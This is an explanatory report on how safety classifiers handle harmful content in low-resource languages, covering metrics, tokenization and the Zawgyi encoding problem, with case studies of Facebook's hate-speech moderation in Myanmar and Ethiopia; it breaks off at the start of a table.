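# Safety classifiers for low-resource languages and small communities, and whether few-shot tuning closes the gap

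## What it takes to classify harmful content in a language

A safety classifier is a model that labels a text as breaking or not breaking a rule, such as a ban on hate speech. Social media platforms run classifiers on what people post, and AI developers run them on what users ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer. Classifiers depend on digital text and on examples labelled by people, and most of both is in English. A low-resource language is one with little digital text, labelled data or testing infrastructure, however many people speak it. Classifiers tend to make more mistakes in these languages, both missing threats and flagging harmless talk. One proposed remedy is to give the model a few labelled examples in the language. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, put this idea into use in 2021 with a system called Few-Shot Learner.

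### From pretrained model to verdict

Platforms used to train a separate classifier for every language and every type of harm. Many companies now adapt one general language model instead. Nicholas and Bhatia described this change, which happened within about five years, in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (2023).

The first stage is pretraining, in which a training program hides words in a huge body of text and adjusts the model's parameters until the model predicts the hidden words well. Meta's widely used XLM-R model was pretrained this way on text in 100 languages. After pretraining, the model can turn any sentence into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and sentences from similar contexts get similar vectors. *Large Language Models in Non-English Content Analysis* (2023), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT),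 gives the example of "It's so cold outside!" having a vector close to that of "I better wear a jacket".

The second stage is fine-tuning, further training on labelled examples of the task. Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*, did this for Tigrinya, which about 10 million people speak, mainly in Eritrea and Ethiopia. They hired nine native speakers to label 13,717 YouTube comments as abusive or not, and also by sentiment and topic. For each comment the pretrained model produces a vector **h**. A final layer multiplies it by a set of weights and adds a constant, z = w·**h** + b, and a sigmoid function squeezes z into a score between 0 and 1:

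score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training penalises confident mistakes. If a comment is abusive, the penalty is −log(score), so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 and a score of 0.02 gives about 3.9. The training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the total penalty over all the examples. Once trained, the classifier labels a comment abusive if its score is above a threshold. Gaim and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, but a platform can choose another value. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless posts but misses more abuse.

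A platform may delete content that scores above the threshold, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. A guard model instead checks the messages going into and out of a chatbot. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, for example, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA fine-tuned Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, for 12 languages. Their guard takes in the user's request, an image if there is one, the chatbot's answer and, optionally, a written policy, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" rather than a score.

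Moderating social media and screening chatbot use are becoming more similar technically. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta had begun testing moderation tools built on large language models. But people arguing under a video use slang, sarcasm and local politics, while someone misusing a chatbot mostly writes instructions, so a classifier's good results on one kind of text are weak evidence of how well it will handle the other.

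### Counting the mistakes

A classifier can flag a harmful text (a true positive, TP), flag a harmless text (a false positive, FP), miss a harmful text (a false negative, FN) or leave a harmless text unflagged (a true negative, TN). The usual performance measures are ratios calculated from the counts of these four outcomes.

- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches: TP / (TP + FN).
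- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful: TP / (TP + FP).
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either of them is low.
- Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of the classes, here harmful and harmless, so that the rare class counts as much as the common one.

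Suppose people write 1,000,000 posts in each of two languages, and 5,000 in each are hateful. In language A the classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In language B the figures are 40% and 3%.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Hateful posts missed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 9,950 | 29,850 |
| Precision | 29% | 6% |
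| F1, hateful class | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| F1, harmless class | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Macro F1 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Even in language A, most flagged posts are harmless, because 1% of the many harmless posts is more than 80% of the few hateful ones. A reviewer reads three or four flagged posts to find a hateful one in A, and about 16 in language B. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, doesn't reflect this problem. It is 98.9% for A and 96.7% for B, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.5%. That program would have a macro F1 of 0.50, so B's 0.55 is little better than flagging nothing.

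The rarity in this example is realistic. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had native annotators label random samples of all the tweets from one day in September 2022. Hate speech averaged 0.7% of tweets across eight languages and four English-speaking countries. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample from the same day and put the average across the eight languages at 0.29%.

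Most test sets contain a much larger share of hateful text than real posts do. According to *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, 31% of the texts in English hate speech datasets are hateful, against 0.16% of real Nigerian tweets. At 31%, the classifier for language A would have a precision of 97% and the one for B 86%, with no change in either model. Real systems also score higher on such test sets. *HateDay* reports average precision, which summarizes precision across all thresholds, of 40% on academic datasets but 9.4% on representative tweets.

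On those tweets, the best available system for each language averaged 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Plentiful data does not by itself make a language easy to classify. English has plenty, but its best system reached only 10.1%, about the same as Arabic and far below French at 37.7%. Tonneau and colleagues found that many of the English tweets given the highest scores were rude but attacked no protected group.

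### Why a language can be hard

The most basic shortage is text for pretraining. CDT notes that mBERT, an early multilingual model from Google, was trained on 15.5 gigabytes of English and as little as 10 megabytes of Yoruba. The available text in smaller languages often comes from Wikipedia, the Bible or parliamentary records, or is machine translation posted online, and none of it resembles a comment thread.

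Multilingual models partly make up for this through cross-lingual transfer, which means applying what they learned in one language to another. Nicholas and Bhatia give an example from Turkish. A model may never see the Turkish words for "rain" and "umbrella" together, but if it links each to its English counterpart, it also learns the connection between them. Transfer works badly for insults. The Basque word for "dove", *uso*, is also a homophobic slur, but a model that interprets Basque through English associates it with peace. CDT describes a harder case from Assam in north-east India, where "Bangladeshi Muslim", a neutral phrase in most places, casts local Muslims as foreigners, a meaning no dictionary would give.

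A classifier also depends on its tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Frequent words in well-represented languages stay whole, while others break into fragments. In *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages*, Teklehaymanot, Yadeta and Nejdl (2026) found that XLM-R cuts an average Amharic word into 2.07 pieces and an average Tigrinya word into 3.13. Both languages use the Ge'ez script of Ethiopia and Eritrea. Longer sequences take more computation to process, and the fragments carry less meaning.

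Worse, a character may be missing from the vocabulary. The model then replaces it with a generic "unknown" symbol, and the word's meaning is lost. Tigrinya added eight characters to the Ge'ez set, and CDT reported in 2023 that a multilingual model may lack a letter that Tigrinya uses and other Ge'ez-based scripts do not. Rest of World's *AI moderation is no match for hate speech in Ethiopian languages* (2023) brought the problem to a wider public. But the problem varies by model. When Teklehaymanot and colleagues took Tigrinya words that were absent from their training text, XLM-R's tokenizer could reproduce 99.5% of them exactly, so for that model, at least, missing letters matter far less than the splitting of words into fragments.

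To repair the tokenizer, the researchers also added 30,000 Ge'ez-script pieces to XLM-R's vocabulary, which reduced Tigrinya words to an average of 1.69 pieces. But when they fine-tuned the model to pick out names in Tigrinya text, accuracy on the most affected words fell from 94.6% to 87.6%, because the model had not been pretrained on the new pieces. Accuracy rose to 95.7% only after further pretraining on some 265,000 lines of Amharic and Tigrinya. Some of that gain may come from the extra text alone, since they did not give the original model the same pretraining. On Amharic sentiment, the task in their set most like moderation, the repaired model was no better than the original. A better tokenizer therefore saves computation but does little to make up for a shortage of text.

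Classifiers also have to handle variation in dialect, script and spelling. Arabic dialects differ so much that a harmless word in one can name an armed group in another. Nicholas and Bhatia recount that Palestinian activists blamed such a mix-up for the removal of posts documenting abuses. Many people also mix languages or scripts within one message, which linguists call code-switching, or improvise spellings. Gaim and colleagues found Latin letters in around 64% of the Tigrinya comments they collected, with no agreed standard for spelling, and even a tokenizer that covers the Ge'ez script perfectly doesn't help with that text. Safety tests seldom include such writing. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) cite filters that blocked 97.9% of harmless code-switched queries because they treated unfamiliar text as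 an attack.

### Three kinds of scarcity

"Low-resource" is a loose term. Mustafa and Wu split it into three conditions that often occur together but need not.

Data scarcity is a lack of text for pretraining and fine-tuning. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much usable text exists in a language. Researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource, for example, although about 230 million people speak it natively. The classification CDT uses puts Bengali one step higher, among medium-resource languages, so researchers don't all draw the boundary in the same place.

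Evaluation scarcity is a lack of tests made for the language. Bengali is relatively well covered because researchers have built safety benchmarks specifically for it. The languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, and the Indigenous languages of the Americas, have very few such tests. Institutional scarcity is a lack of the research groups, trained annotators and community involvement needed to produce the data and the tests.

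A few labelled examples address only part of the first condition, and finding out whether they helped can take far more labelling than the tuning did. For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues had three people label each of 20,000 random tweets per language, or 60,000 judgements. In Indonesian, where 0.3% of tweets were hateful, that yields only about 60 hateful tweets on which to measure recall. A team that can label only 200 posts can tune a classifier, but at that rate a random sample of 200 would probably contain one hateful post or none, which is too few to measure how well the classifier performs.

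### With no examples, a few, or thousands

Developers can apply a model to a new language in four ways, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Zero-shot classification uses no labelled examples in the target language. A developer might fine-tune a multilingual model on English hate speech and run it on Tigrinya posts, or give a large language model a rule and a post and ask whether the post breaks the rule. In few-shot prompting, the developer adds a few labelled examples to that request. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the examples must be included again with every post.

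Few-shot tuning changes the model's parameters using tens to a few hundred labelled examples in the target language. *Opir* (2026), a paper on compact safety classifiers, lists one such method, SetFit, among the efficient alternatives to large language models. SetFit compares examples in pairs, moving the vectors of two hateful posts closer together and those of a hateful and a harmless post further apart, and then fits a simple classifier to the vectors. Pairing gives the model more to train on, since 100 examples make 4,950 pairs. Full fine-tuning uses thousands of examples, such as the 12,317 comments in the Tigrinya dataset's training set.

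"Few-shot learning" can mean either prompting or tuning, and a claim about one may not hold for the other. Prompting needs no training run and lets a moderator change the examples in an afternoon, but it relies entirely on what the model has already learned of the language. Tuning can teach the model something new, but with only a few examples, it can also teach a false rule based on which ones happened to be included. CDT recounts how Perspective, Google's tool for spotting toxic comments, flagged the Italian word *sfiga*, "bad luck", as hate speech. Only three training examples contained that string of letters, and two of them were hateful, because *sfigati* means "losers".

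Developers commonly work around the shortage of labels by translating examples from English. The multilingual versions of *Opir* were trained on machine translations into 23 languages, and Singh and colleagues translated their own English image-and-text examples for the Nemotron guard. Translation produces large amounts of training data quickly, but the examples describe harms that someone first thought of in English, so adding more of them won't supply cases such as *uso* used as an insult.

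### The moderation gap

A moderation system needs human moderators as well as a classifier. In their 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold in any language that gave both high precision and high recall, so moderation can't be fully automated. The scores were still useful for choosing which tweets to review, since about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. In a simulation using the platform's reported staff numbers, English, French and German readers would have seen meaningfully less hate, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese stayed "effectively unmoderated". Spanish is a high-resource language, so the problem there was a shortage of moderators.

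Classifying harmful content in a language also requires the capacity to handle appeals. CDT argues that whoever reviews a contested removal should be proficient in the language of the post. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, suggest comparing the share of appeals that succeed in different languages. They concede that this comparison can mislead if users of the smaller language do not know they can appeal.

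The moderation gap, then, is the difference between two languages in three things:

1. harmful content missed, which is 100% minus recall;
2. harmless content wrongly removed, for which the false-positive rate is the nearest measure when removal is automatic;
3. human review available, meaning reviewers and appeals in the language, relative to the posts that need them.

In the worked example, the classifier misses 20% of hateful posts in language A and 60% in language B, and it flags 1% of harmless posts in A and 3% in B. B also needs more than twice as many reviewers to read the flagged posts. Mukherjee and Mathew propose comparing classifiers by dividing the F1 score in one language by the F1 score in English. If A were English, B would score 0.26. This ratio is useful for detecting a problem, but it doesn't account for review or show whether the problem is missed hateful posts or flagged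 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold in B would narrow the gap in missed hateful posts and widen the gap in flagged harmless ones, without improving the classifier.

The number of languages a system supports doesn't measure any of the three. Meta states in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its older ones covered around 80 languages. A system covers a language once it can process text in that language, which the classifier in language B can also do.

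## Myanmar, 2013 to 2019: few Burmese readers and two ways of encoding the script

In Myanmar, millions of people joined Facebook before the company had more than a handful of reviewers who could read Burmese. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a Reuters investigation (Stecklow, 2018), examined the consequences. In 2012 only 1.1% of the population used the internet. The government opened the telephone market to foreign companies in 2013, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. Reuters reported that by 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription, and that for many people using the internet meant using Facebook.

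Much of what spread there was hatred of the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in western Myanmar. In August 2017 the security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. According to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), people linked to the military and to Buddhist nationalist groups had flooded Facebook with incitement before the campaign. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had violated the Genocide Convention, the first time it had condemned a state for genocide, as AFP reported in *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026).

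### How many people could read the posts

Amnesty notes that Meta has never disclosed how many Burmese-speaking moderators it employed during the violence of 2017. For earlier years, Reuters relied on messages that Facebook employees had written in a private chat group. The figures for 2018 come from two of the company's product managers. In *Update on Myanmar*, Su reported over 60 reviewers in June, and in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) reported 99 native speakers in November. Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon compared the figure of 99 with the number of users in *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*, a report for the magazine Frontier Myanmar.

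| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Facebook users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer | Who reports the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2014 | 1 | – | – | Reuters, Amnesty International |
| Early 2015 | 2 | – | – | Reuters |
| Later in 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million | about 1.8 million | Reuters |
| 2017 | undisclosed | – | – | Amnesty International |
| June 2018 | over 60 | 18 million | under 300,000 | Su |
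| November 2018 | 99 | 20 million | 202,000 | Warofka |

Su wrote that Facebook had had Burmese-language reviewers "for several years", while Frontier's reporters wrote that in 2017 it lacked reviewers proficient in the language. Both can be true if there were very few reviewers. The user counts for 2018 also vary. If Facebook had the 18 million users in Myanmar that Reuters reported in August, it would have had one reviewer for about every 182,000 users in November.

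Either way, Myanmar was worse off than the average country. Victoire Rio of the Myanmar Tech Accountability Network told Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon that the global average was one reviewer to 115,000 users. Facebook said its Burmese review ran around the clock. If each of the 99 reviewers worked a 40-hour week, about 24 were on duty at any moment. Most worked in Ireland or Malaysia, and Rio pointed out that those in Ireland had often not lived in Myanmar since the country came online, so they had missed the years when its online slang developed.

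Before 2016, the consultancy Accenture handled much of the review work in Manila, through an outsourced operation called Project Honey Badger. Nobody there spoke Burmese at first. A former worker told Reuters that when reviewers could not understand possible hate speech, they answered "I don't know the language" and left the problem to Facebook. Former reviewers also described judging 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each. Facebook said it set no quota.

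These reviewers worked through a queue of mostly user-reported posts rather than searching for hate speech, and few people reported posts in Burmese. Su blamed the reporting tools, the display of fonts and unfamiliarity with the rules. Even persistent activists had trouble reporting posts. One reported a photograph of an aid worker with a caption calling him a traitor to the nation, and Facebook answered that the photograph broke no rule. According to Reuters, an employee explained only after six weeks of complaints that the activist had reported the picture and not the words above it.

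In 2018 Reuters and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, collected more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims. Some had been on Facebook for six years, and the vast majority were still there in early August, four months after Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that he was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers. Reuters and the center searched specifically for such material, so their count can't be turned into a rate of missed posts. Many of the items compared people to dogs or maggots or urged others to shoot them, which Facebook's written rules already plainly prohibited, so better wording would not have caught those items.

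In the same year, the United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar concluded that the role of social media in the atrocities was "significant". Its members had repeatedly reported a post that drew calls to kill a human rights defender, and they described Facebook's response as "slow and ineffective". They did not quantify how much violence Facebook posts had led to, and asked for an independent examination of that question.

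### One script, two encodings

A Facebook official acknowledged to Reuters that the company's software also had difficulty interpreting Burmese script. Reuters tried Facebook's feature for translating posts into English, which translated a call to kill every "kalar" (a slur for Muslims) in Myanmar as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook replied that a different system detected hate speech, so the mistranslation is not direct evidence about the classifier. But the way phones in Myanmar stored text was an obstacle for both systems.

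A computer stores each character as a number, called a code point, and a font turns the numbers into shapes. Unicode, the international standard, gives every character in every script its own code point. Most people in Myanmar used a font called Zawgyi, which draws Burmese from the same range of numbers but assigns some of them differently. Four neighbouring code points illustrate the problem:

| Code point | Meaning in Unicode | Meaning in Zawgyi |
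|---|---|---|
| U+1039 | stacks the next consonant underneath | silences a consonant's vowel |
| U+103A | silences a consonant's vowel | adds a "y" sound |
| U+103B | adds a "y" sound | adds an "r" sound |
| U+103C | adds an "r" sound | adds a "w" sound |

The order of the characters can differ as well. Some vowels appear to the left of a consonant on the screen, although Unicode stores them after it. Zawgyi allows either order, so two different strings of numbers can look identical to a reader. It also has several code points for some characters, depending on the characters beside them.

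A classifier trained on Unicode posts may learn to recognize a slur as a certain sequence of code points. The same slur typed in Zawgyi may be a different sequence, which the tokenizer splits into different pieces. The result is effectively misspelt nonsense to the model, so the score can fall below the threshold even though a reader with a Zawgyi font sees the slur spelled normally. Training on both encodings avoids some of these misses but divides the labelled data. If 900 of 1,000 labelled posts are in Zawgyi, the model has only 100 examples from which to learn the Unicode spellings.

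Over 90% of phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi in 2018, according to Su. Facebook's help pages and reporting instructions were in Unicode and appeared garbled on those phones, so the encoding problem reduced user reports as well as the accuracy of the classifiers.

Facebook's engineers described their remedy in *Integrating autoconversion* in 2019. About a year earlier, they had begun converting all Burmese content to Unicode before it reached the classifiers. A small model estimated which encoding the writer had used, and a converter then rewrote Zawgyi text as Unicode. The engineers also used conversion to display posts properly on readers' phones. The app identified a phone's font by measuring the width of a test string, since code points that merge into one character in one encoding stay separate in the other.

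The estimate has to be probabilistic because the code points themselves carry no label. Facebook adapted a method from Google's open-source myanmar-tools library and trained it on public Facebook posts whose encoding it already knew. The model learns how likely each series of code points is in Zawgyi and in Unicode. In simplified form, it compares each code point c with the one before it and adds up the evidence:

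evidence for Zawgyi = Σ [log P(cᵢ | cᵢ₋₁, Zawgyi) − log P(cᵢ | cᵢ₋₁, Unicode)]

A positive total favours Zawgyi and a negative one Unicode. The method is weaker on short texts, as Facebook acknowledged for messages and comments, because they contain fewer pairs of code points. If each pair is twice as likely in Zawgyi as in Unicode, ten pairs give odds of 1,024 to 1, but two pairs give only 4 to 1. An insult in a comment thread may be only a word or two long, and a wrong guess either leaves Zawgyi text unconverted or scrambles text already in Unicode. Some publishers also wrote everything twice in a single post, once in each encoding. A converter that assigned one encoding to the whole post would garble half of it.

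Conversion let Facebook pool its labelled examples, which made each one more useful without any new labelling. It did not help with languages such as Shan and Mon, which people could not write in Zawgyi and for which Facebook still had to find data and reviewers. People in Myanmar speak more than 100 languages, and local technologists doubted that Facebook could moderate languages other than Burmese.

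### "Kalar" and "ta-yote"

A system that reads the characters correctly may still mistake what a word means in a particular post. In May 2017, three months before the military campaign, Facebook began removing posts that contained "kalar". The word traditionally referred to people of Indian origin, but nationalists had turned it into a slur against Muslims, especially the Rohingya. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* collected examples of the posts removed. Facebook had taken down posts with words that contain the same characters, such as *kalar htaing* (chair), *kalar pae* (split pea or chickpea), *kalar oat* (camel) and *kalarkaar* (curtain). It had also removed a pun about curing back pain, because "cure" followed by a question particle looks much like the slur.

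One user suggested that the filter check the neighbouring characters. This would have stopped it from removing posts about chairs and chickpeas, but not posts that discussed the slur. Facebook removed posts criticising racism, and when the writer Aung Kaung Myat told his friends that the word was banned, it removed his post and stopped him from posting for 24 hours. Other users mocked the filter by writing about sitting on a chair and eating split-pea curry. A Burmese reader could have recognised most of these mistakes at a glance.

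Having Burmese readers does not always prevent mistakes. *Myanmar bot* describes a 2021 case decided by the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Facebook's moderation decisions. After the military coup that February, a user posted suggestions for cutting off the army's money and included a swear word with *ta-yote*, which can mean either China or Chinese people. Facebook's rules prohibited cursing people for their nationality but allowed cursing a state. Four reviewers, all from Facebook's Burmese team, judged the post to be hate speech. Two translators for the Board, asked separately, had no doubt that *ta-yote* meant the Chinese state, since the passage was about Chinese policy in Hong Kong.

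The difference was partly due to an unpublished Facebook instruction to treat the phrase as an attack on Chinese people as well as the state, unless the user made clear that only the state was meant. The Board recommended that Facebook make its internal guidance available in the language that moderators review, and questioned whether their training was adequate. The "kalar" filter failed because it ignored context that any speaker would have seen. In the *ta-yote* case, speakers read the whole post but applied a rule that favoured removal when the meaning was in doubt.

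The mistake could also affect the classifier. Facebook's systems had automatically picked a reshare of the post for a classifier training sample, and a reviewer labelled it as violating. An automated account then traced the original, which about half a million people had seen and nobody had reported. One wrong label among thousands does little damage, but a default rule produces the same wrong label for similar posts, and a classifier can learn that pattern as readily as a correct one. Adding more examples from the same reviewers would reinforce it.

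### What the proactive rate leaves out

Facebook's main public evidence of improvement was its proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that it had found before any user reported it. In Myanmar this rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third, when Facebook acted on about 64,000 items. Warofka presented the increase as progress in detection.

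Let P be the items that Facebook found itself, R the items it removed after user reports, and M the hateful items it missed. If all the removals were correct:

proactive rate = P / (P + R)

recall = (P + R) / (P + R + M)

M does not appear in the first formula. In the third quarter of 2018, P was about 40,300 and R about 23,700, and those two numbers are compatible with almost any recall:

| Hateful items posted (hypothetical) | Acted on | Missed | Recall | Proactive rate |
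|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 64,000 | 16,000 | 80% | 63% |
| 640,000 | 64,000 | 576,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 3,200,000 | 64,000 | 3,136,000 | 2% | 63% |

The bottom row is plausible. Amnesty International quotes an internal document from July 2019 that estimated the company took action against "approximately 2% of the hate speech on the platform". That estimate was for Facebook as a whole, so recall in Burmese may have been higher or lower.

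The rate can also rise because users report less, even if detection doesn't improve. Suppose Facebook finds 8,000 items itself. Those items make up 13% of removals if user reports lead to another 53,500, and 63% if reports lead to only 4,700. This is a serious weakness in the measure for Burmese, where reporting was already difficult.

Detection probably improved. According to a policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute, the 13% proactive rate in late 2017 amounted to at most 2,000 to 3,000 items a month, assuming Facebook removed no more per quarter then than in late 2018. On that assumption, the number of items Facebook found itself grew at least about fivefold. But the proactive rate also counts mistaken removals, so a filter that took down posts about chairs as hate speech would raise it. Rio told Frontier that she had noticed an increase in moderation errors in the third quarter of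 2018, when the rate reached 63%.

Estimating M requires labeling a random sample of everything posted, as Tonneau and colleagues later did for tweets. Only Facebook could draw such a sample of its posts in Myanmar, so outsiders have had to test the platform with material they already knew to be hateful.

In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's review of adverts by submitting eight in Burmese that contained hate speech against the Rohingya, taken from examples in the UN Mission's report. Facebook approved all eight. Global Witness withdrew them before they could appear, and later ran a similar test in Ethiopia. The sample is small, but if the review had caught half of such adverts, the chance of all eight getting through would have been 1 in 256. Adverts go through their own review before publication, so the result does not measure recall for ordinary posts. It is still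 striking, because Facebook could check these texts before anyone saw them, and it had admitted four years earlier that it had done too little.

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) describes a larger test, using ordinary posts. Researchers found 232 posts between August 2025 and July 2026 that they judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. More than half targeted the Rohingya. Within a month, 132 had disappeared through Facebook's own systems, other people's reports or deletion by the writers. The researchers reported the remaining 100, and Facebook removed three. It removed 13 more after appeals, leaving 84 online, or 36% of the total.

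The researchers chose the posts through searches, recommendations and referrals, so 36% isn't an estimate for all hate speech in Myanmar, but it does suggest that reports now add little to what the first stage catches. Many rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after a report, so Human Rights Myanmar suspects that some cases closed automatically without anyone assessing them. The researchers excluded the most dangerous posts and reported them at once. Of the posts they kept, only 1% openly incited physical harm, and most mocked a group's identity or accused all its members of crimes. A classifier trained mainly on explicit threats would miss much of this material.

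### Missed removals or ranking?

Amnesty International calls the shortage of moderators a significant factor in Facebook's failure to remove hateful posts. But it argues that moderation alone is inadequate, because Facebook's algorithms amplified such posts. Facebook earns money from adverts, and people see more adverts the longer they stay. Its algorithms therefore promote posts likely to draw reactions, comments and shares. Inflammatory posts draw many of these, so more people see them, and the response encourages their writers to post more.

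As part of a campaign against hatred in Myanmar, Facebook released "flower speech" stickers that people could place on hateful posts as a peaceful reply. An activist involved told Amnesty that the algorithms counted the stickers as engagement, which made the posts more visible. Amnesty also cites internal research from 2016, which found that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism, and a 2019 document in which a former employee called virality and recommendations a significant part of why hate speech flourished.

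Facebook acted on only an estimated 2% of hate speech, so reducing the reach of the rest could prevent more views than removals did. If all hateful posts had equal audiences, removing 2% of them would prevent at most 2% of the views, while reducing the reach of the other 98% by a tenth would prevent almost 10%. Facebook could do this without a classifier or anyone who reads Burmese, by giving less weight to shares or comments for every post in every language. To reduce the reach of hateful posts alone, it would have to identify them first. In 2018 Facebook began to limit the distribution of violent and dehumanising comments in Myanmar while reviewers checked them, and it needed a classifier to find those comments.

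Nobody knows how much ranking contributed in Myanmar. The internal documents concern Facebook's products generally, and the sticker story is one activist's account. Human Rights Myanmar tried for months to measure amplification but gave up because platforms disclose too little data. The mechanism Amnesty proposes is plausible, and Facebook's staff described it too, but nobody has published the figures needed to compare its effect with that of missed removals. A classifier with much better recall would have helped either way, since a post that Facebook removes early has little time to spread.

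Meta, however, had for years described Facebook as a neutral platform that malicious people misused and that failed to moderate hateful material adequately, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022). When Amnesty asked what it had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms from amplifying hatred, Meta replied that its investments since then had been "significant" and that litigation prevented it from discussing the earlier period. In court, Meta argued that the complaint contained no facts connecting the military's use of Facebook with the 2012 attacks that made one plaintiff flee, according to MediaPost's *Judge Dismisses Complaint Against Facebook Over Rohingya Genocide*.

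The International Court of Justice has since held that decades of discrimination and hate speech contributed to the genocidal acts, according to LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026). The ruling was against Myanmar and did not make Meta liable.

Rohingya refugees began legal action against Meta in the United States and Britain in December 2021. The plaintiffs in the American case asked for at least $150 billion. A district court dismissed their claim because it was filed too late, and in April 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online companies from being treated as the publisher of what their users post, and under the court's precedents, choosing which posts to show to whom counts as publishing. The judges applied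 the same protection to the complaint that Facebook had no way to report posts in Burmese, because they regarded it as a complaint about moderation. They did not decide whether ranking had contributed to the violence.

All three judges added that their court had stretched Section 230 too far. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). As of 1 November, the case was not on the Ninth Circuit's list of full-court rehearings (*Status of Pending En Banc Cases*, 2026), and the dismissal stands.

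## Ethiopia since 2019: languages without working classifiers

In November 2021, the Associated Press reported on CBS News, after reviewing internal company documents, that Facebook saw its work in Myanmar as a model for other countries. Ethiopia was then in a civil war between federal troops and the forces of Tigray, its northernmost region. The war began in November 2020 and ended with a peace agreement in November 2022. *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (Ali, 2026) puts the number of dead at about 600,000. Prominent Facebook users called for the murder of Tigrayans, and Amnesty International concluded in *‘A death sentence for my father’* that many of the failures in Myanmar had happened again.

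Facebook ranked countries by their risk of violence. High-risk countries could receive translated rules, classifiers in their official languages and teams that responded quickly to incitement, according to Platformer's *The tier list*. Ethiopia ranked high by early 2020. But Facebook did not start improving detection in Amharic and Oromo, the country's most widely used languages, until the end of that year, around when the war broke out, according to International Crisis Group's *What Facebook Does (and Doesn’t) Have to Do with Ethiopia’s Ethnic Violence* (2023).

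During the two-year war, Facebook also set up crisis centres that sometimes caught posts ordinary review had let through, but each ran for only days or weeks. The Oversight Board describes a case from November 2021 in which users and automated systems flagged a post that urged the army to turn its guns on the prime minister's group and threatened soldiers who refused to surrender. Two Amharic-speaking reviewers left the post up, and the crisis centre then sent it for another review.

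### What Facebook could read, and when

Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's language coverage comes from the Facebook Papers, internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Facebook offered its service in 110 languages but could review posts in only 70. Haugen said the company usually added a language during a crisis and that even a minimal moderation system could take a year to develop.

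Published accounts of the Ethiopian classifiers conflict, partly because they describe different dates. According to a document cited in a Reuters report on Euronews (2021), Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo in 2020. In June 2021, before a national election, Facebook (2021) announced that it now detected hate speech in both languages automatically. *From Detection to Counterspeech* (Chala, 2026) recounts Haugen's statement that October that the classifiers covered two of Ethiopia's six most-spoken languages, which is consistent with Facebook's announcement.

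The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that Facebook still lacked hate speech classifiers in Ethiopia in late 2021. For Amharic, this is hard to reconcile with a case from that year in which, according to the Oversight Board, Meta's "automatic Amharic language systems" flagged a post. The Council may have been describing the situation in 2020. Crisis Group writes that the company's algorithm could not adequately detect harmful posts in Amharic or Oromo, which could mean either that the classifiers were poor or that there were none.

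When the papers came out, a spokesperson said the company had expanded the local languages it supported to include Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray. In the statement, which appears in Vice's *How Facebook Is Stoking a Civil War in Ethiopia*, the spokesperson attributed this to more staff and review capacity, so it is not evidence that the company had classifiers for the four languages.

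| Language | Automatic detection of hate speech | Reviewers, by June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
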